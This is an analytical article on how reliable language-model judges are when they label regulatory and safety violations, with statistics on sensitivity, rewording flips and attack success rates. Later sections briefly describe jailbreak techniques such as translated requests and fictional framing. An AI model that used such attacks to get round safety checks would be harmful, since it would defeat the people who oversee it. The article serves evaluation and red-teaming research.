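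Dou and colleagues built FinGuard by training Qwen3-8B, which had scored 23 on responses, on 495,590 examples. They then had the model write new queries and classify them. The reward for writing a query was highest when the model classified it as intended about half the time, which favoured queries of moderate difficulty. This second stage added six points on queries but less than one on responses.

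FinGuard's training data and original test came from the same pipeline, so Dou and colleagues also tested it on rules from ten policy documents from new sources. Three experts wrote 100 queries, all of which violated those policies. FinGuard's F1 rose from 68 to 94 after it was trained on queries generated from the documents, which means it caught 52 of the 100 violations before that training and 88 afterwards. But because the test had no compliant queries, a model that had only learned to flag more queries would have improved in the same way.

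### Procedure and intent

FinGuard's query scores varied by topic, from 96 on data security to 82 on corruption. Dou and colleagues say this is because clearly defined procedural rules are easier to apply than rules that depend on intent and context, which is plausible. A request to skip a required approval can be recognised from what the user wants to do. But a payment to an official's relative may be a bribe or a fee for real work, and the request can be worded the same way in both cases.

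People can also disguise their intentions. In one test query, a user asked how to make a payment system less sensitive when it handled transactions from certain partners, and insisted that nobody was trying to bypass compliance. The experts labelled this as a failure of internal controls, but Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3Guard all labelled it safe.

But the scores by topic can't be compared directly, because the share of unsafe queries also varies.

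| Topic | Unsafe queries | F1 from flagging everything | Qwen3.5-397B | FinGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and IT | 95.5% | 97.7 | 77.7 | 96.3 |
| Market manipulation | 75.9% | 86.3 | 85.0 | 93.0 |
| Accounts and payments | 61.9% | 76.5 | 72.9 | 92.9 |
| Corruption and benefit transfer | 61.0% | 75.8 | 78.4 | 82.1 |

Almost every data-security query was unsafe, so flagging all of them would have beaten FinGuard. Corruption and the rules on accounts and payments make a fairer comparison because their shares of unsafe queries are almost equal. FinGuard scored eleven points higher on accounts and payments than on corruption, which supports the explanation, but Qwen3.5-397B scored five points lower. FinGuard also did well on market manipulation, which, like corruption, often depends on intent. Some judges probably do handle procedural rules better than rules that depend on intent,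 but these figures are weak evidence that all of them do.

The breakdown also covers only queries, so it measures how well a judge recognises that a user is asking for something forbidden. This can be easier or harder than deciding whether a chatbot's long answer provides it.

### Trading rules with an exact answer

When a judge disagrees with experts, the experts may be wrong. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ReguSim* by using trading rules that a program can check. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had placed orders in a simulated stock market, and a trading engine had accepted or rejected each one. In late September 2026, Luo and colleagues gave four newer models the rules, the state of the market, the trader's portfolio and an order, and asked whether the engine should accept the order. They tested 128 accepted orders and 128 rejected ones, with 32 rejections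 of each of four kinds.

The table shows how many of the rejected orders each judge wrongly accepted. Some totals are below 32 because a few answers were invalid.

| Reason for rejection | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little cash or too few shares | 15 of 31 | 6 of 32 | 23 of 29 | 22 of 31 |
| Selling shares bought the same day | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
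| Price outside the daily limit | 0 of 31 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Too much total exposure | 0 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 31 |

None of the four judges wrongly rejected an acceptable order, but three of them missed about half or more of the orders that the trader couldn't cover. The overall accuracy figures, which were between 90% and 97%, obscure these misses.

This may be a problem with arithmetic more than with understanding the rules. To check whether a trader can afford an order, a judge has to multiply the number of shares by the price and compare the result with the available cash. Some of the shortfalls may have been tiny, because the trader's prompt rounded cash to the nearest dollar. Most breaches of the daily limit, by contrast, were probably obvious, because the simulation included price jumps of around 15% and the limit was 10% or 3%.

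Luo and colleagues also showed the judges the trader's explanation of why the order was compliant. Claude Fable 5.1's false acceptances rose from 8 to 19 of the 128 rejected orders. When the prompt also told it to check cash, holdings and each of the limits, its false acceptances fell to 2. The other three judges showed no clear change in either case. When another version of the prompt revealed the engine's decision, three of the judges made almost no mistakes, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still accepted 17 of 31 orders that the engine had rejected for lack of cash or shares.

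Doing the calculation in ordinary code would avoid most of these errors. An evaluator could handle the annuity rule similarly, first checking parts such as whether the chatbot asked for the customer's age and income, then asking a model whether the recommendation had a reasonable basis.

The same four judges did worse at recognising market manipulation. Luo and colleagues generated 900 trades, half of them part of a manipulation pattern, and showed the judges each trade with up to eight neighbouring ones. F1 was 61 for GPT-6 Astra, 62 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 71 for Kimi K3. Flagging every trade would have scored 67. Kimi K3 found 92% of the manipulative trades, but only 60% of the trades it flagged were manipulative. Both figures were about 75% for Claude Fable 5.1.

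These scores came from trades with neutral account names. When the names hinted at each trader's role, F1 was 8 to 18 points higher, so the models were relying partly on those hints. Chatbot evaluators could create the same shortcut by leaving a label such as "attack prompt" in the transcript.

Luo and colleagues also trained a much simpler model, a standard statistical classifier called logistic regression, on another 900 labelled trades. It did better, scoring 89 with 17 numbers calculated from the same trades the language models were given. As with FinGuard, the training and test cases came from the same generator. For example, its trades that manipulate the closing price always have a quantity of 800. The classifier scored a perfect 100 on this type of manipulation and may have relied on such regularities, which real manipulators would have no reason to reproduce.

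### A committee that missed four of five violations

Rules for AI agents are often less exact. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that companies set money aside to compensate users whose agents break stated promises. To test the scheme, they had three models, Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, label whether each of nearly 400 recorded agent runs contained a violation, and used the majority label.

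Two people independently labelled 30 runs from each of two benchmarks and then resolved their disagreements. On τ³-bench, which simulates customer service, the committee agreed with them on 27 runs. On ClawsBench, which simulates office work, it agreed on 24 and found only one of the five violations that the people had identified. The published figures imply the following counts:

| ClawsBench runs | Committee: violation | Committee: no violation |
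|---|---|---|
| People: violation | 1 | 4 |
| People: no violation | 2 | 23 |

The model's labels agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, but sensitivity was 20% (one of the five violations) and kappa was 0.14. With so few violations, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. The human labels were also an imperfect standard, since the people agreed with each other on 27 of the 30 runs before discussion, with a kappa of 0.52.

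The rules in this test were an office assistant's operating policy, which is closer to a company's code of conduct than to law. One rule tells the agent to change its approach after more than three identical requests. In one run, the agent reread a document several times while making a single edit. The people counted this as a violation, but the committee didn't. Hua and colleagues describe the rule as a way to stop agents from getting stuck in a loop, so the disagreement was over whether to apply the rule's wording or its purpose. The committee seems to have applied the purpose, as the judges in He and colleagues' tests tended to do when nobody told them how to read a rule.

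The committee labelled eight of the 60 ClawsBench runs as violations, and Hua and colleagues used those labels to evaluate their detection system. If the committee missed violations in the full set at a rate similar to that in the sample, the true number could be much higher than eight, and the system's measured performance reflects how well it matches the committee's judgments.

### Easy and difficult criteria

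Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, examined how chatbots answer people who show signs of psychosis. They rewrote descriptions of patients as 16 messages to a chatbot and collected a response to each from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about the responses. Two people and three model judges answered all seven questions for each of the 64 responses, giving 448 labels per judge.

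The two people had a kappa of 0.80 with each other and then agreed on a consensus label for each item. Against that consensus, three models from 2025 had kappas of 0.75 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 0.68 (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model) and 0.56 (Kimi K2).

Agreement varied widely between the seven questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 1.00 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, which a judge can check by looking for a referral. For the majority vote of the three models, agreement was lowest on whether a response encouraged or embellished a delusion, with a kappa of 0.34. Some of these cases were clear, such as when a user claimed to have special powers and to be under attack, and Llama suggested creating a "physical or metaphysical barrier" for protection. But a sympathetic reply that repeats the user's own words is much harder to classify.

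Reese and colleagues had only 64 responses for each question, all to the same 16 messages, so the differences are imprecise. The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. If they misread what counts as embellishing a delusion, a model's correct label could be marked wrong.

A single score for the annuity rule would have the same weakness. A judge might almost always notice when a chatbot failed to ask about the customer's income, but often disagree with experts about whether the product suited the customer. An average across these duties would be useful only if each came up about as often in practice as in the test.

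### Judges with different thresholds

Model judges also differ in strictness. On Marino and colleagues' five-point scale, o3 mini's average score was nearly a point higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's for the same excerpts. When judges answer only yes or no, this difference appears as split votes.

In early 2026, Brackin used a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to judge privacy policies. Each judge compared a promise in a policy with a practice described elsewhere in the same policy. The rate of contradictions depended on how many judges had to find one. Of the 293 pairs from the 2026 collection of policies, all three judges found a contradiction in 12 (4%) and at least two did in 32 (11%). The split votes imply that at least one did in about 60 (20%). Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48.

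These totals don't show whether the same judge was always the strictest. Judges may have split on some pairs because they differed in how they interpreted the prompt's rule that statements about different products don't contradict each other. The panel still confirmed several pairs in which a company made a promise about one product or group of users, such as Uber's guest users, and then described a general practice without mentioning an exception. A judge could reasonably think that Uber's general statement covered guests too, but a majority vote doesn't make that reading consistent with the prompt.

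The judges also confirmed contradictions more often among pairs that Brackin's own software would have ruled out. One of its filters removes pairs in which the practice falls under a standard exception, such as sharing data with the customer's consent. Thirty such pairs had reached the judges from an earlier run, and the panel confirmed eight of them (27%), compared with 9.5% of the others. Either the filter was discarding real contradictions or the judges were ignoring valid exceptions, and a privacy lawyer would have to read the pairs to find out which.

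Brackin reviewed all 111 contradictions the panel confirmed across two collections of policies and found none clearly wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but a single reviewer who already knows the verdicts is likely to find them reasonable. The review also didn't cover the pairs the panel had rejected, and in a pilot study, judges had dismissed some pairs that a human reviewer considered genuine contradictions.

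### Why agreement between judges can mislead

Two model judges can agree almost perfectly and still be poor at finding violations. Suppose each judge flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, and 91 of those are flagged by both. They agree on 982 outputs, and their kappa is 0.90. If 200 of the outputs are violations, each judge has found at most half of them. Kappa would still be 0.90 if there were only 100 violations and each judge had found nearly all of them.

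Models that agree closely aren't guessing, but they can share a habit of reading rules broadly or skipping arithmetic. In Luo and colleagues' test, models from four companies all accepted orders the trader couldn't cover. On ClawsBench, at least two of the three models must have failed to flag each of the four violations the committee missed.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a panel of judges can be. Reese and colleagues found that the majority vote of their three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly below the 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Two weaker judges can outvote a better one. The judges' kappas with each other ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, which could have helped identify the judge that differed most from the others, but finding the best judge required the comparison with people.

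### Similar models, very different results

Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 120 of the 128 bad orders in Luo and colleagues' test, a sensitivity of 94%. In the same study it found 75% of the manipulative trades. A slightly earlier version, Fable 5, was part of the committee that found one in five violations on ClawsBench, and Kimi K3 was used in all three tests, so the age of the models can't explain such large differences.

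The order test was easier in several ways. The prompt stated the rules and gave every fact needed to apply them, and the engine's decision was certain. For some of the manipulative trades, the label depended on the end of a trading period, which the judge couldn't see. On ClawsBench, a judge had to read a long record of an agent's work and decide which of ten rules might apply, and some of those rules were open to interpretation.

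The source of the test material also matters. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the EU AI Act excerpts, following instructions on whether and how to breach a particular article. Dou and colleagues, by contrast, rewrote many of their queries to disguise the violation, and gave each forbidden query a lawful counterpart with similar wording. For example, they paired "How to fabricate financial statements" with a question about how to identify fabricated ones. GPT-5 came close to the experts on the excerpts, while GPT-5.1, though newer, did much worse on the financial queries and responses.

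Finally, the studies use different measures. The ClawsBench committee agreed with people on 80% of runs, but its F1 was only 25. Even if every study reported F1, the results would not be comparable, because F1 rises with the share of violations. If one in 100 orders in the order test had been bad, instead of one in two, a judge with the same sensitivity that wrongly rejected 1% of good orders would have had a precision of about 49%. None of the four judges wrongly rejected an order in that test, but it included only 128 good orders, so it could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of 1%.

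## How wording changes a model judge's verdict

Evaluators usually test a model judge with a single version of the rule in its prompt. If the judge labels the same conduct differently when someone rewords the rule, the violation rate depends partly on who wrote the rubric. This can happen even when the rule isn't ambiguous.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy given to a model judge, kept each recorded AI agent run the same, and counted how often the judge's verdict flipped between "safe" and "unsafe".

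### Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning

The policy had six short criteria. An agent's run was unsafe if, for example, the agent helped with illegal activity, shared user data without authorisation, or took a consequential action the user hadn't verified. The runs came from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Four fairly small models judged between 200 and 500 runs each, and a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol, judged 200.

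Another model rewrote the policy in three ways that were supposed to preserve its meaning. Under one clause, an agent must not share private information without verified authorisation. The first rewrite put this in the passive voice. The second used synonyms, replacing "must not share" with "is prohibited from disclosing". The third put the exception first, so that sharing was acceptable with verified authorisation and a violation without it.

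Three people checked whether each rewrite kept the original's strength of obligation, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict for uncertain cases, and threshold of risk. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that all six were unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until they passed too.

A lawyer might have been less willing to accept that the synonym version kept the original meaning, because it also replaced "authorization" with "consent", and a court can authorise a disclosure that the person concerned never consented to. That difference hardly matters in a general safety policy, but it could decide a case under a privacy law.

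### Random variation between runs

A model judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, but this doesn't remove all the variation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 questions based on real cases. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again.

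Weng and colleagues therefore ran each judge three times on the original policy and subtracted the disagreement between these runs:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

The excess flip rate is $P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$, where $P_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that differ between two identical runs.

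For example, suppose a rewrite changes 24 of 200 verdicts, or 12%. The judge also labels each of the 200 agent runs three times with identical input, and on 15 runs one answer differs from the other two. Two of the three possible pairs of answers then disagree, so each of those 15 runs counts as two-thirds of a flip. That adds up to 10 flips in 200, or 5%. Subtracting this from 12% gives an excess flip rate of 7%.

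Subtracting the share of verdicts that change without a rewrite can make a noisy judge look stable. A judge that tossed a coin would change half its verdicts after a rewrite and half without one, giving an excess of zero. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports a less extreme case, in which judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 under two wordings of the same instruction. In one set of tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same score only 63% of the time, whether the wording changed or the prompts were identical. Claude Haiku's scores matched 79% of the time across wordings and nearly always on identical prompts, so it had a far larger excess despite being the more consistent judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results from a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. All five of Weng and colleagues' judges agreed with themselves at least 93% of the time.

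Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of rubrics for model judges, used five runs after finding that about 60% of apparent failures became correct on repeated sampling, with no change to the rubric. That figure overstates the benefit because it covers only cases the judge first got wrong, and some of the judge's correct verdicts would presumably have changed too.

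### What happened when the exceptions moved

The table gives the excess flip rate for each rewrite, with the judge's disagreement between identical runs in the last column.

| Judge | Passive voice | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three | Identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
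| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed about 14% of DeepSeek's verdicts, compared with 5% between identical runs. The difference is 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 14.6). Weng and colleagues report this as the largest effect of any rewrite that preserved the meaning, but their results also show an effect of 10.4 points for Gemini when the policy was in the passive voice.

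DeepSeek's result is more dependable than Gemini's. When Weng and colleagues collected the verdicts again, also with three identical runs, DeepSeek's excess for moved exceptions was 9.5%, while Gemini's for the passive voice had fallen to 2.1%. The companies may have updated the models in between. DeepSeek also had an excess for moved exceptions under a second policy (7.2%) and on a third benchmark (4.1%).

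In 153 of 735 comparisons, Gemini's answer to the reworded policy was too malformed to read. Counting all of these as flips would raise Gemini's overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

A judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the most affected under the second, with an excess of 6.1%. Claude Haiku's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

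In one run, an agent republished material from a public-health website. Human labellers judged this safe, as did DeepSeek under the original policy and the passive version. When the policy listed its exceptions first, DeepSeek judged it unsafe on the grounds that the agent had shared copyrighted content without verified authorisation. It seems to have applied a rule about private information to a public web page.

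Some flips are improvements. In another example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge called the run unsafe every time until the exceptions were moved to the front. It then called the run safe, which looks right. The excess flip rate doesn't distinguish flips that improve a verdict from flips that make it worse, and a judge that was consistently wrong would have a rate of zero.

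Details with no bearing on the rule can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, the four smaller judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts, before any correction for random variation. Of the 43 changes, 35 were from safe to unsafe, so the judges may have treated official-looking text as a sign of strictness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in *Safer or Luckier?* that an output's tone and framing can also sway safety judges.

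### Strict and lenient versions of one policy

A judge could pass all of these tests by ignoring the policy, so Weng and colleagues also tested two versions that changed the policy's meaning. In the strict version, they used phrases such as "no exceptions" and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. In the lenient version, they prohibited only clear and significant breaches and told the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

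Switching from the strict to the lenient version of the policy changed 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, 35% of Gemini's, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 71% of DeepSeek's. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe to safe, as expected. The judges were clearly using the policy, but the range from 32% to 71% suggests they disagreed about how much more the lenient version allowed.

The direction of the changes doesn't show that each one was right. ASSEBench's human labellers judged every run under both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues call a run "clear" if it got the same label under both. On these clear runs, the four smaller judges still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. Some of these changes could be justified, because the two new policies may have differed more than the benchmark's two standards. But strictness made no difference to the human labels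 on these runs, so at least some of the judges probably changed too many verdicts. A better test would have a separate human label for each version of the policy. FlexBench, a benchmark introduced in *FlexGuard* (2026), takes this approach, with labels for the same content under strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

Other studies found that judges respond too little to changes in a rule. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition made any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. Another classed as unsafe even neutral questions about sensitive topics, such as where to find resources on self-harm. On prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%.

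The two results can both be right. Weng and colleagues' policies mostly changed how much doubt a judge should tolerate, whereas Alloula and colleagues' definitions required judges to call a harmless question unsafe, against their training. Financial rules often require judges to flag text that seems harmless, since a chatbot's annuity recommendation can sound friendly and sensible and still be a violation. As a partial remedy, Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and left out any mention of safety, and the judges responded more than twice as strongly to the new definitions. An evaluator could easily try this with a regulatory rubric.

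*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested compliance judgments more directly, with five models and rules from 20 domains. Many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule, replaced it or reversed its meaning. The rule affected verdicts much more in cases where it determined the correct one, so some verdicts stayed the same because the conduct would look wrong under almost any rule. That explanation works less well for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which the researchers reversed a criterion in a health rubric. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

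High stability is hard to interpret without knowing which verdicts should have changed. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models kept the same verdict on 95% and 96% of randomly chosen posts as the researchers added detail to the moderation policy. Most random posts are probably harmless under any version of the policy, so this stability may not be a sign of reliability.

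### Flips on clear cases

Weng and colleagues argue that any variation in a judge's verdicts should occur mainly on cases that people also find ambiguous. They call a flip "unreasonable" if it occurs on a clear run after a rewrite that preserved the policy's meaning. Such flips made up 18% of all flips for GPT-5.4-mini, 29% for Gemini, 31% for Claude Haiku and 43% for DeepSeek. They treat these figures as upper bounds because one of the rewrites put an exception first, which may legitimately draw attention to a particular obligation. Without that rewrite, the range is 15% to 34%.

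GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips from rewording, yet 31% of its flips were also unreasonable. Weng and colleagues conclude that a more capable model doesn't remove the problem. I think this reads too much into the 31%, because the count includes random flips. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek each judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench runs, and GPT-5.6-sol had the same setup. The total also includes flips from two further rewrites that slightly changed the policy's meaning, so three of the five rewrites could produce an unreasonable flip. If flips fell at random, the expected share would be

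$$\frac{100}{150} \times \frac{3}{5} = 40\%$$

GPT-5.6-sol's 31% is below that, and DeepSeek's 43% is only slightly above it. Random changes on clear cases are still a fault in a judge, but averaging several runs may fix them, and they aren't evidence that wording affects the verdict.

The excess flip rate on clear runs alone is better evidence. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant. Rewording therefore does affect the smaller judges on clear cases, raising their flip rates by a few percentage points.

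### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine the three tests into a Policy Invariance Score (PIS), where 1 is the best result and 0 the worst:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4\,\Delta_{\text{flip}} + 0.3\,(1 - R_{\text{dir}}) + 0.3\,U\,]\bigr)$$

$\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the excess flip rate over the three rewrites that preserved the meaning, with negative values counted as zero. $R_{\text{dir}}$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of unreasonable flips. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6-sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how its unreadable answers are counted.

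Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect their own view of how serious each failure is. They tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly all of them. They chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. It doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect the judges' verbal ratings, which run from "Unreliable" below 0.4 to "Robust" at 0.8 and above. With a multiplier of 1, all five judges would be rated "Robust".

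In practice, $U$ accounts for most of the points judges lose. DeepSeek loses about 0.65 points for unreasonable flips and only 0.07 for excess flips. GPT-5.6-sol is the judge least affected by rewording, but it ranks below GPT-5.4-mini because it loses 0.46 points, all through $U$. Because $U$ is a share of flips rather than of verdicts, a judge with two flips, one of them unreasonable, does worse than a judge with 100 flips, 20 of them unreasonable.

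The score also ignores how many verdicts change when the policy becomes more lenient. A judge that changed two verdicts out of 200, both from unsafe to safe, would get the same credit as DeepSeek, which changed 141. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single number can capture both stability under harmless edits and sensitivity to meaningful ones. They edited scientific claims rather than rubrics. Their seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered whether a claim went beyond its evidence.

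Weng and colleagues also propose a reporting form called the Judge Card, which is more useful than the score because it lists each result separately. It also records the model version, the date, the exact policy, the output format, the number of identical runs and any unreadable answers. The version and date are essential because Gemini's results changed so much between the two collections.

### Exceptions and thresholds in regulatory rubrics

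Weng and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to rubrics with hundreds of clauses, terms specific to one jurisdiction or many exceptions. They tested short, general policies, and four of their five judges were small models. A regulatory rubric could lead to more changed verdicts because it has more exceptions to misread, or fewer because its terms are more precise.

The position of an exception can also matter in law. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, a 2025 case about retirement plans, the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that plaintiffs need only allege the elements of the prohibition itself, without addressing exemptions in another section, according to SCOTUSblog. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that when a statute sets exemptions apart from its prohibitions, the party relying on an exemption must ordinarily raise it. Weng and colleagues could reasonably assume that order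 made no difference in their six-point policy, but someone condensing a statute into a rubric can't, and a model judge that changes its verdict when an exception is moved may occasionally be right.

Nested exceptions also cause errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that language models systematically failed to work through rules with three levels, such as an invented law for spacecraft crews that requires 500 flight hours and a licence, exempts anyone aged 60 or over, and withdraws that exemption for orbital missions. Under this law, a 65-year-old without a licence qualifies for a suborbital flight but not for an orbital one. Exceptions may not be the main difficulty in every rule, though. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, the complexity of a rule's sentences was a better predictor of how much verdicts depended on the rule than its exceptions or cross-references were.

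For the annuity rule, an evaluator could have a lawyer approve two rubrics, one that begins with the exclusion for general educational information and one that ends with it. The judge could then label a set of chats several times under each rubric, and the lawyer could review the chats whose majority label changes.

The instruction for doubtful cases needs the same care, because the strict and lenient policies differed on that too. If a rubric doesn't say what to assume about documents outside the chat, such as the annuity disclosure form, a judge may flag every chat when told to mark doubtful cases as violations, or pass every chat when told to lean towards compliance.

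## What labelling errors do to attack success rates

The reported attack success rate (ASR) is higher when a judge flags doubtful chats as violations than when it lets them pass. How far the reported ASR is from the true rate depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and on how often the attacks really work.

### From judge errors to a reported rate

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 adversarial attempts on a bank's chatbot and 50 of the outputs break the rule, so the true ASR is 5%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 45 of the 50 violations, but also 95 of the 950 compliant outputs. The evaluator therefore reports 140 successes, an ASR of 14%. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the judge flags 90 violations and 90 compliant outputs, and the reported rate rises only to 18%.

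The same arithmetic works for any judge:

$$\text{reported ASR} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true ASR} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true ASR})$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, derive this as the average ASR an evaluator should expect, so any one sample will vary around it. Rearranging the formula makes the two effects of judge error easier to see:

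$$\text{reported ASR} = (1 - \text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true ASR}$$

The first term is the minimum reported ASR. With a specificity of 90%, a chatbot that never breaks the rule still gets a reported ASR of 10%. The second term shrinks real differences in ASR, in this case to 80% of their true size.

| True ASR | Reported ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
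| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

This judge overstates low attack success rates and understates high ones. The relative error is largest for fairly safe chatbots, the kind regulated firms want. If a firm's new safeguards halve the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls by less than a quarter.

The judge at least puts the old and new versions in the right order. It might not if its error rates differed between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%. A judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

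| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 84% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who noticed that two of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, a mistake the judges rarely made with other models. Error rates can also vary between attacks, because some attacks cause a model to write nonsense that judges may count as a success. An evaluator who measures a judge's error rates on one chatbot and one attack therefore can't assume that the same error rates apply to every row of a results table.

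### The same outputs under different judges

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 model outputs that three people had already labelled as harmful or not. Each judge's published precision and sensitivity imply the attack success rate it would have reported for these outputs.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
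| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier is a guard model. The other three are small general models that Gao prompted with a short rubric and didn't tune, so better wording or a larger model might have found many more of the harmful outputs. Qwen2.5-7B missed five in six harmful outputs, but it had the highest precision of the four, so an evaluator who checked only its flags would have thought it excellent.

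Judges don't always differ in the same direction. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. One method counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another used a trained classifier. The third gave Qwen3-30B the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a method that rates whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

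| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request translated into a less common language | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Request set inside a fictional story | 66% | 0% | 37% |

For the translated requests, 31 of the 50 final responses from one model only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful help. The classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3-30B on translations and far fewer on fiction, so no fixed adjustment could convert one judge's attack success rate into the other's. Some of the gap also comes from how success is defined, because the first method measures only whether the model refused.

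A judge can get the overall rate nearly right while making many individual mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judging methods on the same human labels. One of its two datasets had 330 responses, all non-refusals, of which people labelled 73 (22.1%) as successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard set of attack tests, was 85.5% accurate. Its published scores imply that it flagged 85 responses, of which 30 (35%) were false positives, and missed 18 real successes. The resulting attack success rate is 25.8%, less than four percentage points too high, because the misses offset more than half of the false positives.

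The best method in Mu's comparison, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and checks the response against each. It was 95.2% accurate on these responses and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks, compared with 5.8% on the other dataset, which included refusals. These error rates are respectable for a test in which the judge sees each attempt once.

### Fifty attempts at the same goal

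Many attackers try repeatedly, and evaluators often count a harmful goal as achieved if the judge flags any one of the attempts. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of compliant outputs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - f)^K$$

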